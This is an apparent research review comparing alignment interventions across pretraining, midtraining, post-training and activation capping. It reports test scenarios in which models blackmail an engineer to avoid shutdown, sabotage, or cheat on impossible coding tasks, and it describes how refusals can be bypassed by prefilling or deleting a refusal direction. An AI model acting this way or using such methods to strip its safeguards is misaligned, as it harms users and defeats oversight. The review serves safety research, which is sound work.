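Later papers reached different conclusions about filtering. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to keep models ignorant of certain technical subjects. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, from the same year, found that toxic text in pretraining helps a model represent toxicity, which can make the finished model safer.

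These findings are compatible because they concern different goals. Filtering is a natural way to remove dangerous knowledge, because a model cannot explain how to make a weapon if it never learned how. It is less suited to preventing bad behaviour, because a model has to recognise cruelty or deception to avoid it.

*Safety Pretraining* tried to get the benefits of both approaches. Besides adding the refusals described earlier, it rewrote harmful web pages to keep the useful information but explain the danger. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the same data. They began with only safe text and introduced the rewritten pages after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never.

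With ordinary text generation, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. This supports the view that a model needs some exposure to harmful subjects. But the design does not isolate the effect of timing, because models that started later were also trained on fewer rewritten pages.

Sam and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations, which few studies of pretraining data have done. A linear probe on the last layer was better at separating safe from harmful web text when the rewritten pages appeared earlier in pretraining. So pretraining data can change how clearly a model represents harm as well as how it behaves. However, the models with the clearest separation were not the safest under ordinary text generation.

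### Does the effect survive in a larger model?

Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, which now makes up a large part of post-training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated the experiment on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same number of misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training that could hide the documents' effect.

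On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. The researchers then ran seven tests of open-ended answers, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations, chosen because models tend to answer deceptively at that point. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five tests. The aligned version did better on a test about blackmail, and the misaligned version did better on one about concern for human wellbeing.

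The three versions had similar average scores in tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat.

Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the untreated version in every open-ended test. If the documents worked by teaching the model what to expect of AIs, the misaligned ones should have lowered its scores. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour in later training. That would also fit the surprisingly good result for misaligned documents in the smaller model.

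The experiment used only one set of documents, which Tice and colleagues had designed to answer a narrow question. These documents did not reliably improve a reasoning model's behaviour, but better ones might.

### Documents about a model's intended values

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic continued training base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. It added stories in which an AI acts on those values, with narration that explains the AI's reasons.

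In the main test, the model acts as an agent and can avoid being shut down by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. The documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar dilemmas. Fiction had little effect on Tice and colleagues' small models, and the difference may come from model size or from the explanations of motives.

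Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining when its safety training did not cover a situation. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversations, while the blackmail test involves using tools. As evidence, they varied the AI's name in a related sabotage scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI was not called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character named Claude, and that the model predicted worse behaviour from other AIs.

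The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but the experiments differed in two important ways. Anthropic's documents explain a whole set of values, while OpenAI's describe single decisions. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct solutions. The effects of the documents may last better when later training supports them.

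OpenAI's experiment also suggests a control missing from Kutasov and colleagues' first test of the stories. They compared the trained model with one trained on no extra documents, but not with one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs. If those stories also reduced blackmail, the improvement would come from the stories' subject and not from their values.

### Does it matter if the values come early?

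*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared early and late training on values more carefully. For about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half harmless, a language model wrote a short first-person comment judging the document against a written constitution. The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. Both then went through the same SFT.

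The early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late model in moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted, such as whether to hide fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The gap was about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The late model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, at least as well as the early model.

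This may explain why Tice and colleagues found late training so effective. Their test closely matched their documents, and starting early seems to help mainly on less familiar problems. However, the trend with size is based on only two pairs of models that differ in both parameter count and training data, and none of these models was trained with reinforcement learning.

The early model's advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, since it appeared only when the SFT conversations expressed the same character as the comments. In another test, the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model that had never read the comments never cited them. So the assistant can use values it learned only in pretraining, if post-training connects it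 to the character that holds them.

That fits the persona selection model, in which post-training elicits a character learned earlier. One SFT recipe on small models is not enough to establish the researchers' stronger conclusion, that post-training cannot give a model values it did not learn in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in three scenarios from 22% to nearly zero by training it on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas. Sonnet 4 may already have learned the relevant values in pretraining, but if so, ordinary text was enough for that.

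### How easily can later training override the documents?

Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested how much contrary evidence a midtrained value can withstand (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026). They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They used midtraining documents to teach one model to follow a charter of fairness rules and another to choose the cheapest crew. Both models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples did not show which motive was correct.

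A model with 110 billion parameters learned different motives from identical examples, depending on which documents it was trained on. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on the profit documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. These replacements contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million tokens about the charter, but the charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

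This is less surprising if the documents act as a prior. Suppose they leave the model 99% confident that the AI follows the charter. Examples in which both motives agree do not change this. Suppose also that in a conflict a charter-follower would choose the cheapest crew 10% of the time and a profit-seeker 90%. Each contrary example then divides the odds in favour of the charter by 9:

$$\frac{99}{1} \times \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.14$$

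Three examples are enough to reduce the model's confidence in the charter to 12%, and this model was given 164. Real post-training data contain mistakes, and developers cannot rely on midtraining to outweigh them. Asking the model about its values would not reveal the change, because the two charter models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often.

Midtraining also only partly made up for rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining on charter documents raised obedience to the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI applying them.

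Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a Gemma model, charter documents made the charter choice 34 percentage points more common after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but only 8 points more common after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues used an artificial task and trained most models only once, but their results give reason not to treat a model's knowledge of its intended values as evidence that it will act on them.

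### Can pretraining data prevent emergent misalignment?

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four finished models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. All four became broadly misaligned with every dataset, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. The model trained on aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

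One explanation is that the documents changed which behaviour the model predicts from an AI assistant, but left its representations of malicious characters intact. Harmful fine-tuning could then still link the assistant to one of those characters. Tice and colleagues did not examine their models' activations, but they have released the models. Extracting persona vectors for malice from all four would show whether the documents changed how the models represent malicious characters.

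O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to contain the effects of harmful training rather than improve the model in general. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model and midtrained the model on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly in a special research setting marked by the token but behave well elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt and tested it without the token.

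The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no special midtraining. On six broader tests of misalignment, its average rate was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model. It still picked up harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, so it had learned from the fine-tuning.

The method did not work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in the harmful training also brought back some bad behaviour, even without the token. O'Brien and colleagues found that using a plain-language system prompt during the harmful fine-tuning, telling the model to give dangerous advice, worked at least as well and needed no midtraining. The prompt works because the model has already learned what dangerous advice is, whereas the new token had no meaning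 until midtraining gave it one.

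## At which stage should alignment work intervene?

The best stage depends on what developers want to change. The base model's training data is the natural place to shape what a model represents and how it predicts an AI will behave. Post-training largely determines when the model refuses, and recent work suggests that it can also improve behaviour in situations well outside its training examples. Developers can adjust a finished model's activations without retraining it, but this helps only if the model already has a good character to preserve.

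### Shaping the base model's data

Post-training starts from whatever the base model has learned, including how it expects an AI to behave. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents still had an effect after SFT and DPO. Marks and colleagues say that some traits developers want, such as comfort with being switched off or with having no lasting memory, are rare in human writing. They recommend writing examples of AIs with these traits and adding them to pretraining or midtraining data.

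Behaviour learned early may also last longer. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two papers as showing that behaviour from pretraining is harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions close to the base model. This gives some reason to hope that the effects of good base-model data would survive heavy reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's larger experiment found little consistent benefit after such training.

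The other objection to intervening in pretraining is the computing it requires. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, for a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Computing needs grow roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at the same efficiency, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens would need about 50 times as much, or a million GPU-hours. A developer who finds a flaw in the documents after a run that large can't easily start again.

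It therefore makes sense to try new documents in midtraining first. The results may understate how much the documents would help if introduced earlier, since *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that starting early helped most on unfamiliar dilemmas.

### Relying on post-training

Post-training lets developers directly reward the behaviour they want, and they can repeat it far more often than pretraining. The best evidence for relying on it comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of compute.

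The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

In another version, all the special conversations were about health, but the model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, most of them unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks that test whether a model cheats, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That score is still low, but the improvement looks like emergent misalignment in reverse, with narrow training on good behaviour having broad effects.

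The health conversations may have strengthened a conscientious character that the base model could already write, so these results don't show that post-training created the traits. Repeating the experiment on base models with different pretraining data would show how much the gains depend on pretraining. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trained model better resisted harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning, but they say further work must isolate the cause.

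### Safety in the first few words

People have long worried that the safety added by post-training is shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers that the researchers supplied. The models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. If a chat model is made to start its answer without refusing, it is likely to continue with a harmful answer.

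Base models also give far fewer harmful answers when the first few words of a refusal are written for them. Llama-2-7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when its answer was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models to continue a refusal, so post-training could make them look safe just by changing the first few words of their answers.

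Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People rarely write example answers that begin by helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to models' more general tendency to continue consistently with what they have already written.

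As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust. Later work has found other ways to extend the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe text much more strongly than standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

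*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess the conversation and commit to a decision before writing its reply. The paper argues that this removes the single weak point at the start of an answer. However, overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe to match, so the reply's safety still depends heavily on that decision. Training also made the reply itself more resistant.

Prateek Mittal, who worked with Qi on the original study, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

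### Reverting towards pretraining

Further training may also undo post-training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that they tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further. They treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data, and conclude that a small amount of new data disturbs the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

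Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on fewer examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. The models given the most examples in the first round started the second round best, but they deteriorated fastest and ended up worse than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues say that cleaning the pretraining data would help, but they do not consider it cost-effective.

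Bad behaviour added by fine-tuning can be as easy to undo as good behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned base models to give safe answers and then unsafe ones, or misaligned answers and then harmless ones. In both cases, the models quickly returned to about where they had started.

Their theory also predicts that narrow training data makes alignment easier to reverse. In its simplest form, the internal pull on a model's safety is

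$$F = -a\sum_i s_i^2 + (1-a)\sum_i u_i^2$$

Here $a$ is the probability of a safe answer, and $s_i$ and $u_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe and unsafe answers. A negative value pulls the model away from safety. Suppose that 90% of answers are safe and that unsafe answers have ten equally likely first tokens. If every safe answer starts with the same token, the value is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe answers also have ten equally likely first tokens, the value is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08.

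The experiments fit this prediction. Models trained on varied safe answers lost their safety more slowly than models trained on a fixed template, even when they were later trained on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This may connect the two kinds of fragility. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's chat version began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", which is the kind of narrow behavior that should be easy to reverse.

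A model that has returned to its old behaviour can still retain effects of the training in between. Huang and colleagues compared models whose behaviour had gone back to roughly its original level. Those with more safety training in their past relearned safety faster, and those with more misaligned training relearned misalignment faster. A developer who repairs a misaligned model and sees only good answers could therefore still have a model that relapses easily. These experiments used small amounts of SFT on models with at most eight billion parameters, so the effect may differ after the much larger post-training runs that companies use.

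Developers can already act on some of this by training models on varied refusals, including ones that come late in an answer. They should also test a model after fine-tuning it further on harmless data, because a model that seems safe at release may become unsafe when a customer adapts it.

### Connecting refusal to what the model knows

A third approach is to make refusal depend on more of the model's existing knowledge. OLMo-3's refusals respond mainly to a harm signal and use little of the model's wider moral knowledge. Deleting a single direction stops them. If refusal drew on more of that knowledge, removing refusal might take more than one edit or do more damage to the model. Reblitz-Richardson raises this as an open question, and the idea is untested.

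Results from Llama-3.1-8B weakly suggest that this approach could work. Its refusals seem to use more moral content than OLMo-3's and are harder to remove, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

Reblitz-Richardson's measurements suggest that training would have to change the attention heads that carry information from the words of the request to the token just before the answer. Moral content is readable at the words of the request, while the decision to refuse appears at the later token. Activations at that later token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four chat models, compared with more than 33 at the words of the request in the three models with a reported comparison.

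Among recent methods, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) comes closest. It inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. At these tokens, a simple probe can detect whether the answer is harmful, and detection gets easier as the answer goes on. This gives the system more chances to use the model's knowledge of harm. North Carolina State University announced a related proposal in which models keep re-evaluating safety while they write. Neither would make refusal draw on a wider range of moral knowledge.

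Using more knowledge could also make refusal worse, because the model might decline harmless requests that merely raise moral issues. If refusal depends on reasons, bad reasons can also affect it. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS's own written reasoning could change its decision about whether to refuse, in either direction.

Researchers could test the idea by fine-tuning two copies of OLMo-3 on the same number of refusals. One copy would train on ordinary harmful requests, and the other on pairs of requests in which only the motive or the consequence determines whether to help. If the second copy kept refusing harmful requests after researchers deleted its refusal direction, without refusing more harmless ones, the wider connection would be worth building.

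### Adjusting activations

The fourth approach leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis. If $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the threshold, the rule is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

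Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8), the threshold is 4 and the activation is (1, 2). The activation scores 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which is 1.8 below the threshold. The rule adds 1.8 times the axis, giving (2.08, 3.44), which scores exactly 4. The rule leaves an activation unchanged if it already scores 4 or more, whereas ordinary steering shifts every activation by the same amount.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

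The cap may also help when nobody is attacking the model. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In one example, Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusions. In a replay of the same conversation with the cap, Qwen gave more measured answers.

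Without the cap, the models Lu and colleagues studied gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, so even after the 60% reduction, at least a quarter of the prompts would still get harmful answers. They also chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these tests, which may make the figures somewhat optimistic.

The capability tests may also have missed a drop in performance. The threshold was close to the average for ordinary Assistant answers, so the cap probably also changes many harmless answers. Any drop seems most likely in fiction and role-play, which the four tests did not cover. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or the most capable systems, and they say using the method in real products remains an open challenge.

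Capping also depends on the Assistant being the character developers want. If harmful training has changed the Assistant, keeping the model near it would not help. Capping therefore works best as an addition to good training.

### Can a probe from the base model audit its descendants?

Developers often make many assistants from one base model, so a probe that worked on all of them would save a lot of effort. Marks and colleagues are optimistic about this because post-training reuses many representations from pretraining. If a deceptive assistant represents its deception much as the base model represents deception by people in stories, ordinary text can supply the examples needed to detect it.

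The transfer results in earlier sections support this for truth and, in most model families, for harm, although Gemma-3's harm probe transferred poorly at a strict threshold. The refusal direction is a poor candidate because so much of it forms in post-training.

A base-model probe is therefore a reasonable starting point, but developers need to check it on each descendant. They could collect a few hundred labelled examples from the descendant, reset the probe's threshold using the harmless ones, and compare the probe with a new one trained on the descendant. If the new probe is much better, the representation has probably moved. If both fail, the result is inconclusive. An assistant may be unsafe even when a base-model probe flags nothing, because the probe cannot be expected to detect something that first appeared in post-training.

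### Comparing an inherited representation with a new one

The right stage for intervention can differ between structures in the same model, as OLMo-3's moral subspace and refusal direction show. The moral subspace forms in pretraining, so changing the pretraining data is the most likely way to change which moral distinctions the model represents. Post-training has so far only rotated the subspace and connected it to new behaviour. However, OLMo-3's developers were not trying to change those distinctions, so post-training might still be able to change them.

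The refusal direction, by contrast, largely forms in post-training. Post-training can change what triggers a refusal, while the base model's training data can probably only redirect refusal, for example by changing how the model represents harm.

Researchers could check both claims by training four models from two base models, A and B. They would midtrain only B on many stories about a kind of wrongdoing that is rare in A's training data. They would then post-train each base model separately with two recipes. Recipe 1 would use ordinary refusals, and recipe 2 would use the pairs described above, in which the motive or consequence determines the answer. These invented numbers show the pattern we would expect if both claims are right.

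| Measurement | A, recipe 1 | A, recipe 2 | B, recipe 1 | B, recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on the new kind of wrongdoing (%) | 60 | 60 | 85 | 85 |
| Share of the effect on refusal from moral directions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The first row changes only with the base model and the second only with the recipe. The researchers could fine-tune all four models on unrelated data and measure again. If Ji and colleagues are right, the differences in the second row should fade before those in the first. But if recipe 2 raised model A's probe accuracy to 85% as well, post-training could change the moral representation, and developers might not need to retrain the base model.
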